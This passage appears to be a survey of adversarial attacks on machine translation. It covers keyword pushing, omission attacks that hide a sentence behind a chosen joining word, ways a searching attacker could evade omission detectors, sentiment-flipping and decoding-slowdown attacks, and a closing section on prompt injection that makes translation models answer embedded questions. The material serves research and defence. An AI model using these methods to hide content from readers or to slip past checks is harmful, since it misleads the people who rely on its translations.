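A replacement must also match the original token in capitalisation and in whether it is a word fragment that continues into the next token.

The next table gives the results against the Transformer under the new rules. People rated the altered sentences from four of the attacks as meaningful, mediocre or meaningless.

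| Attack | Success rate | Share of sentence edited | Meaningful | Mediocre | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWGA | 72.91% | 12% | 34% | 60% | 6% |
| *Seq2Sick*, reversed | 47.19% | 15% | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Targeted Flips | 34.47% | 7% | 26% | 66% | 8% |
| TextFooler, adapted | 32.79% | 8% | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Random replacement | 10.60% | 32% | – | – | – |

Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of *Seq2Sick*'s loss so that the attack removes a word instead of inserting one. Its 47.19% is therefore not a correction of the earlier 59.17%, and its success rate at inserting words under comparable rules is still unknown.

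Targeted Flips scored 34% under the strict rules, well above its 15% valid share under the old ones. Different test examples may explain part of the gap. But an attacker who is allowed to edit the target word will often do so and stop at the first success, even if a valid attack was also possible. Subtracting the invalid successes therefore underestimates what an attack can do when it has to follow the strict rules.

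TWGA has an advantage in this comparison because its loss penalises every dictionary translation of the word, and the test of success requires all of them to be gone. TextFooler and Targeted Flips are designed to remove only the translation in the original output, so they can fail by making the model switch to another one from the dictionary. TWGA also needed fewer queries, about 30 per sentence, compared with 264 for *Seq2Sick* and 1,466 for Targeted Flips.

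### Do the stricter rules work?

TWGA's 72.91% success rate includes every altered sentence whose output lacks the dictionary translations, however odd the altered sentence is. TWGA uses language models to favour fluent sentences, but the success count does not check that the altered sentence is fluent and meaningful, as the rule requires. If the ratings applied to all of TWGA's successes, only about 25% of its attacks would both succeed and use a meaningful sentence, or 69% if mediocre sentences were included. The stricter figure would be 9 or 10% for the other three rated attacks, so TWGA would still be well ahead.

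Even the 25% may be too high. The raters saw 100 examples that all four attacks had succeeded on, which were probably among the easiest to attack. Harder examples may need heavier edits, which would make the sentences less natural.

The dictionary rule is also unreliable, because a dictionary can list too few translations or too many. If it lists too few, a correct translation can look like an error. For instance, if a model translates "working" as 上班 (to be at work) and the dictionary lacks that word, the test counts the translation as a successful attack. New context makes this more likely, because it can require a rarer translation.

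A longer list of translations creates the opposite problem. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (Emelin, Titov and Sennrich, 2020) reports that Google Translate translated "spring" in "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" as "Quelle", a source of water. Without "hot", it correctly used "Frühling", the season. "Quelle" is clearly wrong here, and the attacker changed only the context. But under the rules of Wu and colleagues, adding "hot" would not count as a successful attack on "spring", because "Quelle" is one of the word's dictionary translations.

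Protecting the source word also excludes misspellings, even those a good translator could understand. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the English translation changed from "therapist" to "psychopath". Many German readers would still recognise the misspelled word, and none would take it to mean "psychopath".

Nobody seems to have published a challenge to these measurements or repeated them on a large language model. The most useful alternatives are older than the paper.

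### What a valid push would require

A push is a translation error only if the keyword appears in the output and does not belong in a correct translation of x'. A reference translation of x cannot show whether the second condition holds, because that condition concerns x'.

Banning the keyword's translations from the source, as Wallace and colleagues did, would rule out "dog" for "Hund". But it would not rule out the harmless "programme de sauvetage" that Sadrizadeh and colleagues obtained for "rescue package", because the English word "programme" never appears in the source.

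A ban can also be too strict and exclude real translation errors. Suppose the attacker changes the second sentence of the bridge notice to "It is closed to lorries", and the French output begins "Le pont est fermé" (The bridge is closed). The English now contains "closed", but the model has applied it to the wrong sentence, so a French reader would think the bridge is closed to all drivers.

A better test would use a new reference for x'. In *Towards General Error Diagnosis via Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and Yeung (2023) automatically generate new source sentences with matching references. They find a phrase in the source that matches a single continuous phrase in the reference, and blank out both. ChatGPT then fills the gap in the source, fills the gap in the reference to match, and rewrites both sentences to make them fluent.

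They used these pairs to look for ordinary errors, with no attacker involved. A system passes if its translation of the original sentence scores at least 0.8 on COMET, a neural quality metric, and its translation of the new sentence scores within 0.05 of that. In one case, they replaced "Meta-universe" with "the Metaverse", and the translation service DeepL failed because it left "Metaverse" in English in the Chinese output.

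A researcher could similarly count a push only if the keyword is in the model's output and missing from the new reference. "Hund" would no longer count if the source contained "dog". However, a reference is only one of many correct translations, so if the reference contained "plan de sauvetage", the harmless "programme de sauvetage" would still count as an error. "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air" has no correct translation, so no reference can help with it. A valid push therefore has to start from a meaningful x'.

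Lai and colleagues' round-trip test needs no reference translation, but it scores the whole sentence, so a single wrong keyword might barely change the score.

The experiment by Emelin and colleagues comes closest to a valid test for replacing a word. They chose English nouns with several unrelated meanings, such as "spring" and "boot", and grouped the German translations by meaning, using lists from an online lexical database that they corrected and extended by hand. The attacker then adds or replaces a single adjective. The attack succeeds only if the model translated the noun correctly before the edit and afterwards uses the wrong meaning that the adjective suggests. For example, the model correctly translated "boot" as "Kofferraum" (the boot of a car) when a driver "opens the boot", but as "Stiefel" (the kind worn on a foot) when he "opens the large boot".

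The attack used adjectives that often occur with the wrong meaning in the training data, and needed no gradients. On sets of 10,000 altered sentences chosen for the strength of this association, it succeeded 4.62% to 24.39% of the time, depending on the model and the type of text. These rates are far below TWGA's, but the attacker could make only one small edit and had to produce a specific error.

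Emelin and colleagues also checked whether the new adjective had changed the noun's meaning. Two bilingual judges chose between the correct meaning and the attacker's for 1,000 altered sentences. They also chose between the correct meaning and a random one for 1,000 unaltered sentences that were hard for the models. The judges were wrong on 11.23% of the altered sentences and 11.45% of the unaltered ones, so the edits did not seem to make the sentences unusually ambiguous. But if the judges and the models tended to make errors on the same sentences, some of the successful attacks may have been defensible translations. Asking the judges about only the successful attacks would settle this.

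In exchange for this precision, the attacker has little choice of target. The method can make a system translate the boot of a car as footwear, but it can put "war" into a translation only if a source word can also mean "war".

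## Omission attacks that keep part of the input out of the translation

An omission attack gives people who read the original more information than people who read the translation. The attacker starts with an ordinary text x, adds a further sentence t, and looks for a joining word w that makes the model stop translating before it gets to t. Writing x w t for the three pieces in a row, the goal is

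f(x w t) = f(x)

Suppose x is "The bridge is open", t is "lorries may not cross it" and w is "although". An English reader learns both facts, but if the attack works, a French reader gets only "Le pont est ouvert".

Hiding a sentence reverses the untargeted goal, because the meaning of the source changes while the translation stays the same. A high BLEU score against the original translation is therefore a sign of success. A clean mute also scores fairly high, since it changes only one word, but unlike the hidden sentence, that word was in the original translation.

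### Too sensitive and too insensitive

Researchers who study image classifiers call this kind of failure excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue that neural networks are too sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter and also fail to respond to changes that should. They could alter the content that determines the correct label of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations. They attribute the failure partly to cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. Translation models are trained with the same kind of loss.

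Omission attacks are invariance-based adversarial examples, which change the correct label but not the model's answer. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, distinguishes these from perturbation-based examples, which change the model's answer but not the correct label.

The same paper reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Translation models could have a similar problem. Training a model to give altered sentences their original translations teaches it to ignore alterations, including some that change the meaning, as in Michel and colleagues' training on unconstrained replacements. This might make omission attacks easier, but there seems to be no published test.

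Chaturvedi, KP and Garain (2019), in *Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs*, looked for invariance in translation models by trying to replace as many words as possible in each of 500 English sentences from TED talks without changing the translation. At each step, the attacker picks the word whose embedding has the smallest gradient, because changing it should affect the output least. The attacker then assigns a probability to each permitted replacement, adjusts the probabilities to keep the original translation likely, and chooses the most probable word.

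Against Transformers, the translation stayed exactly the same for 61.6% of sentences into German and 64.8% into French, although the attacker replaced on average 41% of the tokens for German and 36% for French. For example, "Is it something about the light?" and "Is Bald passage about the light?" both became "Geht es um das Licht?" (Is it about the light?).

Two different sentences can correctly have the same translation. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of "He is playing guitar" and "She plays guitar", which should be translated identically into a language without gender markers or a continuous tense. To check for such cases, they also translated the original and altered sentences with models they had not attacked. When they attacked the English-to-German Transformer, its translations of the two versions had a BLEU score of 88.6 against each other, compared with 20.6 to 31.1 for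 three other models. The altered sentences did differ from the originals, so the attacked model's translations should have changed more.

However, most of the altered sentences were also nonsense. "Is Bald passage about the light?" has no correct translation, so a model that skips the stray words may be acting reasonably. An omission attack is better evidence of a fault because the sentence the model leaves out is clear and easy to translate.

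That also makes it easier to defend against. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that training a model against their attack is hard because nobody can supply correct translations of the altered sentences. Any competent translator can supply a correct translation of x w t for a defender to train on.

### A phrase that cuts off whatever follows

The first omission attack on a commercial translator was the "universal suffix dropper" of Wallace and colleagues, in which the attacker searches for one phrase that works after any text. The search starts with seven random tokens and changes them to lower the log-loss of the model's original translation, made without the tokens. Lowering this loss makes the model translate the text as if nothing followed it. The attacker averages the gradient over a batch of texts, which favours phrases that work on all of them. If a phrase makes the model end its translation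 early, everything after the phrase is left out too.

They developed the phrase on their imitation of Bing's English-to-German translator and then tested it on Bing itself. It begins "kostenfrei übrigens categories" (the first two words are German for "free of charge" and "by the way") and continues with fragments of words. They placed it between each of ten openings, such as "Tennis is a racket sport that is played by many", and each of ten endings, such as "the leaders meet tomorrow". In 76 of the 100 combinations, Bing dropped both the phrase and the ending, or left only punctuation in their place.

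The 100 texts reuse the same ten openings and ten endings, so they are weaker evidence than 100 unrelated texts would be. Wallace and colleagues also don't report how often Bing dropped an ending after seven random tokens, or after none. They compared their results with random tokens only for a different attack. The test dates from 2020, so it is weak evidence of how Bing behaves today.

The phrase is easy to detect. Anyone who reads the English text will see gibberish in the middle, and a language model could flag it automatically.

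### One natural joining word

The NMT-Obfuscator attack of Sadrizadeh and colleagues replaces the gibberish with a single word, chosen separately for each pair of x and t. In the notation used earlier for the log-loss, the attacker looks for the w that minimises

J(x w t, f(x))

subject to a limit on the average log-loss that a separate language model gives to the whole text x w t. The first part makes the original translation likely, and the limit is meant to keep the English natural.

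The end-of-sequence token probably accounts for most of the loss. Suppose f(x) has eight tokens and the model still gives each of them a probability of 0.9 when t is present, so that together they add 0.8 to the loss. If the end-of-sequence token then has a probability of only 0.01, because t is still untranslated, it adds another 4.6. A joining word that raises this probability to 0.6 cuts the token's loss to 0.5, and greedy decoding then stops.

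The search begins with a random token as w and repeats three steps, up to 100 times:

1. Move the embedding of w a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. Find the 20 real tokens with the most similar embeddings.
3. Choose the one that the language model GPT-2 finds most natural between x and t, and translate the result. Stop if the translation is within five tokens of f(x).

The published algorithm never checks the limit on naturalness. It only picks the best of 20 candidates, and all 20 may be odd.

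Sadrizadeh and colleagues tried five hidden sentences on English news text. They compared their attack with the suffix dropper, which they adapted to search for a new phrase each time. These are the success rates:

| Hidden sentence | Marian, French | Marian, German | mBART50, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it's all fake" | 92% | 70% | 78% |
| A four-word confession to a crime | 94% | 71% | 78% |
| "the secret code is HX532" | 53% | 45% | 64% |
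| "the revolution will begin at 6pm" | 81% | 50% | 76% |
| "the password is 1234, please do not share it with anyone" | 58% | 14% | 58% |
| Average | 76% | 50% | 71% |
| Average for the suffix dropper | 75% | 52% | 71% |

The joining word hides sentences about as often as the suffix dropper does, but the English is more fluent. Average perplexity was 105 with the joining word and 194 with the suffix dropper on the Marian model for French, 93 and 162 for German, and 97 and 187 on mBART50.

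A text with a perplexity of 105 can still contain a strange word, because perplexity is averaged over the whole text. In a text of 35 tokens with a perplexity of 80, replacing one average token with a word that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity only to about 105. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that the joining word has little influence on the sentence, but they don't report the perplexity of x and t without it.

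Their printed example reads fairly well. The attack added "Although" and a version of the password sentence after a news sentence about the website of the NSA, an American intelligence agency. Marian's French translation left out the added text. It differed slightly from the original translation because "serveurs" (servers) had become singular.

Longer sentences are harder to hide. Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested increasingly long portions of one long sentence, starting with just "The main entrance", and the success rate fell as the text grew. Length can't be the only factor, though, because on both Marian models the five-word sentence with the code "HX532" was harder to hide than the six-word one about the revolution. The code probably splits into several tokens, and a model that has learned to copy codes and numbers may be less likely to leave one out.

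In the one example from a commercial system, the word "this" joined a hidden sentence to a report that inspectors had found horse meat in beef products, and DeepL translated only the report into French. Sadrizadeh and colleagues give no success rate for DeepL, so the example shows that such an omission was possible but not how often it happens.

### How far to trust the success rates

An attack counts as successful if the new translation is within five tokens of the original one. This test is lenient for very short hidden sentences. In French, "it's all fake" could be "tout est faux". With "mais" (but) in front, that adds only four tokens, so the attack would count as successful even if the model translated the hidden sentence in full.

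By this reference's own calculation, the reported BLEU scores put a rough upper limit on how often this happened. If a translation of 27 tokens gains four more at the end, 27 of its 31 single tokens match the original, along with 26 of 30 pairs, 25 of 29 triples and 24 of 28 runs of four. This gives a BLEU score of 0.86 on the 0-to-1 scale that Sadrizadeh and colleagues use. They report an average of 0.96 for "it's all fake" on the French Marian model. If every real omission scored 1 and every disguised failure scored 0.86, about 29% of the reported successes would be failures.

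The same calculation gives about 30% for the four-word confession, with five extra tokens and a reported BLEU of 0.95. Without these cases, the average success rate for French would fall from 76% to about 65%. For the other two models, the upper limit is between 6% and 15% of the successes on the short sentences.

(This assumes that the reported BLEU covers only successful attacks. It almost certainly does. On the German model, the password sentence has a BLEU of 0.99 although 86% of the attacks failed, and a failed attack would usually add a dozen words to the translation.)

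The lenient test is a flaw, but it doesn't account for the results, because the true share is probably far below the ceiling. The three longer hidden sentences also have an average BLEU of 0.96 on the French Marian model, and their full translations would not fit into five tokens. So real omissions must also lower the score slightly by changing words elsewhere, as with "serveurs".

A bigger problem is that Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't report a baseline for how often the models leave out t when it follows x with no joining word. A model trained mostly on single sentences might often stop after the first one anyway, and those omissions would be counted as successes for the attack. They do show that the success rate rises noticeably as the search continues and levels off after about 100 rounds, so the models can't have been dropping t every time from the start. But trying 100 random words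 might also work better than trying one. Comparisons with no joining word and with random words would show how much the gradients contribute.

The experiments also assume that the model receives x and t together. A system that splits text at full stops and translates each sentence separately would have given the model "Although the password is 1234" without any earlier sentence to stop after. Splitting would not help if the attacker joined everything into one long sentence.

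### Omission, muting and undertranslation

Muting removes one word from a statement, while an omission removes the whole statement. Translators also distinguish omission from undertranslation. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, note that MQM, a widely used scheme for classifying translation errors, reserves "undertranslation" for wording that is too unspecific. Content that is missing altogether counts as an omission. Here are three ways to fail at translating "Lorries may not cross it" into French:

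- Undertranslation: "Certains véhicules ne peuvent pas le traverser." (Some vehicles may not cross it.)
- Left in English: "Lorries may not cross it."
- Omission: nothing.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) groups undertranslation with untranslated text and treats omission separately. Its reason is that readers get part of the information from an undertranslation and can see when text is still in the source language, but with an omission they "have no chance to identify the lack of information". For the same reason, the success test for an omission attack compares the output with f(x). If the model left the hidden sentence in English in the translation, the attack would fail because the reader could look it up.

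According to the same scheme's instructions to annotators, a good translation often leaves something out, since the aim is "not maximum but optimal accuracy". A program that looks for omissions therefore has to distinguish harmless compression from lost content.

### Detecting an omission without a reference

Vamvas and Sennrich detect omissions by deleting a phrase from the source and computing how probable the existing translation is without it, using the average log-probability per token. If the translation becomes more probable, it probably omits that phrase. In their example, a German translation leaves out "after landing", and the translation model mBART50 assigns that translation a higher probability when those words are removed from the English source.

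Trying every combination of words would take too long and produce many false alarms. The method therefore uses a parser to find phrases that form a grammatical unit, and tests only those that contain a noun, a main verb, an adjective, a numeral, an adverb or an interjection. It needs no human translation and no training of its own.

The detector closely matches the omission attack because both depend on the probability of f(x) given the longer text. The attacker raises that probability, and the detector checks whether it is still lower than the probability given x alone. In the earlier example, the attacker only had to raise the probability of the end-of-sequence token to 0.6 to stop the translation. Without t, that probability might be 0.98, and the detector would detect the difference. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep searching until the difference disappeared, and a defender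 could respond by using a different model for the check.

The detector is useful but far from reliable on ordinary translation errors. These results for omissions compare it with a model trained on artificial errors. Precision is the share of flagged segments in which human annotators also marked an omission, and recall is the share of segments with an omission that the method flagged.

| | Precision | Recall |
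|---|---|---|
| English to German, deletion method | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| English to German, trained model | 40.3% | 6.1% |
| Chinese to English, deletion method | 25.8% | 62.0% |
| Chinese to English, trained model | 49.6% | 9.4% |

The true precision is somewhat higher because the annotators missed some errors. Vamvas and Sennrich give examples of errors that the method found but all three annotators overlooked. Vamvas and Sennrich also excluded segments with more than one sentence, though many omission attacks take that form. A whole missing sentence should be easier to find than a missing phrase, but their results can't confirm that.

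The method would not help much against muting, because the detector would never test the English word "not" on its own. Its parser classes "not" as a particle, and particles are not on the list of word types to test.

*Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) describes a newer detector, which looks for source words that have no counterpart in the translation. It computes an embedding for each word of both texts and gives a source word a high score if even the most similar word in the translation is not very similar to it. If a French translation omits "lorries", for example, none of its words will be very similar to "lorries", so that word will get a high score.

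In a long document, the search can wrongly match "lorries" to a mention of lorries three pages later. The method therefore divides the table of similarities into a two-by-two grid, keeps the blocks where the texts match best, and repeats this with smaller blocks until it reaches single words. It ignores words outside the matching blocks.

They tested this on real omissions in translations submitted to a 2024 competition. They measured the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen omitted word higher than a randomly chosen word that was not omitted, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For whole documents, the grid raised this probability from 0.831 to 0.867 for English to German and from 0.733 to 0.788 for Japanese to Chinese.

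A detector that scores 0.867 can still raise many false alarms, because omissions are rare. If a translation leaves out 10 words of a 1,000-word document, the detector might find eight of them and also flag about 200 others. A hidden sentence would stand out more, as a run of flagged words in one place. An attacker could make the sentence less conspicuous by reusing words from the surrounding text.

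Asking a language model to match up the words doesn't solve the problem. When Wastl and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a single example and asked it to align whole documents, its error rate was between 0.94 and 1.00 for all six language pairs, compared with 0.18 to 0.63 when it received one sentence at a time.

### Length checks and back-translation

The simplest check compares the translation's length with the source's. Suppose x has 27 words and a complete translation would be about as long as its source. Hiding "it's all fake" and a joining word makes the translation 13% too short, which could easily be normal variation. Hiding the password sentence makes it 31% too short. A length check therefore works best on long hidden sentences, which are also the hardest to hide.

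*From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) examines English translations of Buddhist texts in Pali by four language models. Among the translations that differed most from three human versions, length correlated only weakly with serious errors (−0.12, compared with −0.53 for COMET). Length may be a better guide to omissions alone, since this correlation covers serious errors of every kind. But the model with by far the most omissions, Grok 4.3, produced translations that were on average 6% longer than the human ones.

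Back-translation is a stronger check. If f(x w t) = f(x), translating the output back into English gives something like x without the hidden sentence, so a person who reads only English can see that something is wrong. The check can fail if the model used for back-translation also omits or heavily rewords text.

To automate this check, it's better to test separately whether each source sentence has a counterpart in the back-translation than to use an overall similarity score. If x comes back word for word, BLEU falls by only 14% when a four-word addition is missing and by 36% when a twelve-word addition is missing.

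Neural quality scores are also unreliable for some incomplete translations. *M^2PO* (2025) compares two such scores with human judgments of how much of the source a translation covers. It describes a "Zone of Uncertainty" at coverage scores between 30 and 80, where translations are often partly wrong and the quality scores are not a stable guide. A translation model's average log-probability has the same problem.

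Some translation software already checks for omissions. The system in *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) can retry a translation or switch to a fallback when a check raises an alarm. Its evaluation tests whether the software responds correctly to an alarm, but not how accurately the checks find real omissions.

All these checks need the source text, so the platform that runs the translation is in the best position to use them. The reader may never see the original, and the person who wrote it is usually the attacker, who has no reason to check it.

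### Omissions by current translators

Current language models still leave out parts of a text without an attack, but how often depends heavily on the model and the text. Metzger and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 to translate 1,700 passages each. They had three other language models judge the 1,203 translations that differed most from the human versions. Omission or truncation was the most common type of serious error, accounting for 52 of the 169 serious errors.

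Grok 4.3 produced 48 of the 52 cases, which is 2.8% of its translations, while the other three models together produced four in 5,100. These are minimum figures, since the judges saw only the most unusual translations. In a check, the panel found two thirds of the serious errors that one of the researchers had marked. The models also had to translate several passages per request and return them in a structured format, which may have made them more likely to lose text than in ordinary use.

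*On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) tests eight models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on material from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Omissions made up less than 5.4% of cases for every model. Mistranslation was much more common, at 25 to 36% even for the best models.

Omissions are more common in translations into some languages. In *SiniticMTError* (2025), they account for 14.2% of the errors annotators marked in Mandarin translations and 21.6% of those in Cantonese. The Cantonese translations average more than one omission per sentence. Only one model translated into each language, so the difference may be due to the models as well as the languages.

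These figures don't measure resistance to attack. A model that rarely drops a sentence by accident may still drop one after a carefully chosen joining word, and it seems no one has published a test of this on a large language model. Such a test would need two comparisons that the 2024 experiments lacked, one with no joining word and one with random joining words. It should also check whether the hidden sentence itself is in the output, however short it is.

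## Attack goals that the three categories do not cover well

The attacks described so far make a translation worse, control chosen words in it, or cause it to omit part of the source. Several published attacks do not fit these categories well. In some, the attacker wants something else, such as a positive translation of a negative review or an output that runs on for hundreds of tokens. Others have familiar goals but use new methods.

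### Changing the class of a translation

Someone promoting a film abroad may not care how the translated reviews are worded, as long as they sound positive. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) describes ACT (Altering Class of Translation), an attack for such goals. The attacker picks a classifier F that sorts target-language texts into classes, such as positive and negative, and then looks for an x' that means much the same as x but for which F(f(x')) ≠ F(f(x)).

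One successful attack changed "one of the more irritating cartoons" to "one of the more distasteful cartoons". Marian translated "distasteful" into German as "geschmackvollsten" (most tasteful), so a German reader would think the reviewer liked the cartoon.

The attacker can also succeed by accident, because the classifier makes mistakes of its own. When an ordinary word-substitution attack changed a review to "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting", the French translation was correct and still gloomy, but the classifier labelled it positive. ACT is supposed to fool the translator, so the search stops only when two conditions hold:

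- The BLEU score between the original and the new translation is below 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The classifier's raw score for some other class is more than 2 above its score for the original class.

The attacker has no access to the model's gradients, so there is no loss to differentiate. Instead, they rank the source words with a search score:

S(x') = w_z(x') + 3 × sim(f(x), f(x'))

Here w_z is the classifier's raw score for the original class z, and sim is the BLEU score between the two translations. A word matters if removing it makes S fall. Suppose the classifier gives the original translation a score of 3 for "negative", so S starts at 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. Removing one word lowers the classifier's score to 2 and leaves the translations 0.9 similar, which gives 4.7. Removing another lowers the classifier's score only to 2.5 but halves the similarity, which gives 4.0. The attacker tries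 to replace the second word before the first because removing it lowers S more, although the first has more influence on the classifier. The replacements come from one of two attacks on text classifiers, TextFooler or BAE. TextFooler uses words with similar embeddings, and BAE uses a language model's suggestions.

These are the success rates against Marian's English-to-French model. Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured them with a second classifier that the attacker had not used.

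| Texts | ACT with TextFooler | ACT with BAE | TransFool | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 40% | 38% | 10% | 9% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 36% | 32% | 11% | 9% |
| News, by topic | 23% | 8% | 3% | 2% |

The comparison is unfair to TransFool and the nearest-neighbour attack, which were not designed to change a class. But it shows that damaging a translation and reversing its sentiment are different goals, because attacks that are good at the first rarely achieve the second.

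Some of ACT's successes are not translation errors. An English classifier gave the altered review the same label as the original in only 72% of cases. In the rest, the attack may have changed the sentiment of the English review, and a faithful translation would reflect that change. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required the English label to stay the same, the success rate on the first set of reviews fell from 40% to 34%.

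They also showed native or highly proficient speakers 80 French translations from successful attacks, but the result is hard to interpret. They report 71.3% agreement between the speakers' labels and "the ground-truth labels (in the dataset)". Taken literally, this means most of the translations kept their original sentiment, and the attack mainly made the classifier mislabel them. They conclude the opposite, so they probably meant agreement with the classifier's new label. Even then, the classifier was wrong about almost three in ten of these translations.

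This attack can be untargeted or targeted in the sense used for image classification, because a translator followed by a classifier is itself a classifier. It isn't targeted in the sense of muting or pushing, because the attacker doesn't choose any words. For film reviews, untargeted and targeted attacks are the same, because there are only two classes. For news there are four, and the success rate was 22.8% when any other topic counted as a success and 11.2% when the topic had to be "World".

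ACT therefore has a target, but a very large one, consisting of every sentence the classifier would put in the chosen class. Liu and colleagues had a smaller target in their attack on speech translation, where they accepted rewordings of an insult.

A classifier's label is also only a rough measure of a translation's meaning. In one news example, the attack replaced "flights" with "boeing", which Marian translated as "sangliers" (wild boars). The French translation described a plan to cut 37 wild boars at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and the classifier's label changed from "Business" to "World". The attack counts as a success, although readers would not take the text for world news.

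ACT does not fit the template's comparison text well, because the researcher compares labels as well as texts. It also reverses the required stability, since the wording must change a lot. The most dangerous reversals of meaning may change very little wording, and such reversals can fail this test. Removing "not" from the French bridge notice would fail, because the result still has a BLEU score of 60 out of 100 against the original translation.

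### Threats from gibberish

Wallace and colleagues call another of their attacks "malicious nonsense". The attacker records the translation of a threat or an obscenity, then replaces tokens in the source one by one while keeping the log-loss of that translation low. The attacker stops just before the translation changes. Ideally, the source ends up meaningless while the output is still a fluent threat. In one example, Google translated "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" into German that means "I will bomb the country."

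That input isn't entirely meaningless, since "tobobombier" contains "bomb" and "Land" is German for "country". A person who had seen the translation could guess where it came from, though few people would call it the correct translation.

Wallace and colleagues measured how often the method works on 200 ordinary news sentences, not on threats. On their imitations of the Google, Bing and Systran translators, they could alter 88% to 91% of the sentences without changing the output, replacing on average 29% to 37% of the tokens. Between 11% and 17.5% of the altered sentences also worked on the real systems. About two thirds of the tokens stayed in place, so many of the altered sentences may have been partly readable. The figures are better evidence that the translators were insensitive to changes than that they turned nonsense into threats.

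The attack has the same equation as an omission attack, f(x') = f(x), and the same loss as the suffix dropper. It is also close to the attack in which Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced as many words as possible without changing the translation. But the harm is the opposite of an omission, because the translation contains something that isn't in the source. For the reader, the result is more like pushing, except that the extra content is a whole sentence rather than a keyword.

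This case does not fit the template's source constraint well, because the attacker has to destroy the meaning of the source, which other attackers have to preserve. The comparison text is also unusual because it is the translation of a sentence that the attacker never submits to the victim.

It is less clear who would be harmed. Wallace and colleagues suggest that such outputs could offend users and embarrass the company that runs the translator. A filter that checks only the source text for threats might also let the gibberish through.

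### Output that does not stop

The computation a translation system needs depends mostly on the length of its output. The decoder stops when it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a preset maximum length. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) searches for small edits to the input that delay this token until the output reaches the maximum. It extends NMTSloth, an earlier tool that covered only translation models.

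An attack that prolongs decoding is the reverse of an omission attack, in which the attacker tries to make the end-of-sequence token more likely. Under greedy decoding, the end-of-sequence token doesn't need a tiny probability, because decoding continues as long as some other token is more likely at every step. If a normal translation has 20 tokens and the limit is 200, as it is for one version of mBART50, the attacker can make the decoder run for ten times as many steps.

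Attackers with access to the gradients use them to choose the edits, while those without access first find the source tokens that most influence the output. Either way, they can change characters, replace tokens or alter the sentence structure. In one case, adding the letter "b" to a word in a German sentence increased a Helsinki model's translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

Feng and colleagues tested nine models, including several translation models. Changing a single character or token increased average response time by 325% to 3,244%, depending on the model, and energy use by 344% to 3,616%. At the upper end, one request takes as long as 33 normal ones. On mobile devices, the altered inputs drained more than 30 times as much battery power as normal ones.

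They also tried four existing methods designed to produce wrong outputs, and report that these did not make the models noticeably slower. Bad translations are therefore not usually long. This is good evidence that attacks meant to increase computation belong in a separate category, even though a translation with hundreds of extra tokens would also count as a successful untargeted attack.

This goal does not fit the template well. The required change is in the number of tokens, nothing in the output has to stay the same, and the researcher compares running times or energy use instead of texts. The victim is also different. Most attacks in this field mislead the reader, but this one mainly makes the reader wait, and the company running the service pays for the computation.

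Feng and colleagues consider lowering the maximum output length impractical as a defence because the length of normal outputs varies so much. A limit that was too low would cut long translations short, creating the kind of omissions that other attackers try to cause. Feng and colleagues instead suggest running a detector that checks each input before the model processes it.

### Instructions in the source text

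Prompt injection makes a language model obey an instruction in the source text instead of translating it.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, tested prompt injection with 817 general-knowledge questions. Before each question, they added an instruction to answer it instead of translating it. They counted how many outputs ended with a question mark, as a translated question should.

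They avoided BLEU because it can score an answer to a question higher than a translation of the question. In one of their examples, the reference is a question about which movies are "still banned in Australia for being offensive". A good translation with slightly different wording scores 23, while the answer "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" scores 39 because it repeats more of the reference.

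Averaged over the models Sun and Miceli-Barone tested, adding an instruction reduced the share of outputs ending with a question mark from 90% to 63% for German to English, and from 73% to 49% for English to German. The models often failed to translate English questions even without an added instruction. Sun and Miceli-Barone suspect that a question is more distracting in the language a model handles best. The T5 models could only translate out of English, so the averages cover different models in each direction, which may explain part of the gap. But a gap also appeared for Russian, which they tested with the same models both ways. The shares for ordinary questions were 90% into English and 71% out of it.

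Larger models sometimes did worse when the instruction was present. In translation from English into German and French, the largest of the older GPT-3 models did much worse than the medium-sized ones, but two later models of the same size reversed that trend. For Llama 2, a single example translation in the prompt was enough to avoid the trend.

Miceli-Barone and Sun then extended the test to every language pair in the 2024 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition. Their suite has six versions of each question: the plain question, the same direct instruction as before, and four versions that imitate the format of a prompt. These four are written as if the translation were already finished and a new task followed. Two include an example question and answer, and two use JSON, a data format that software often uses to pass text to a model.

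The next table shows how different types of system handled the plain questions and the direct instruction. GPT-4o mini classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

| Type of system | No question mark, plain | No question mark, instruction | Judged an answer, plain | Judged an answer, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 2% | 38% | 6% | 46% |
| Language models fine-tuned to translate | 2% | 5% | 6% | 26% |
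| Commercial online translators | 0% | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Other competition entries | 22% | 28% | 6% | 22% |

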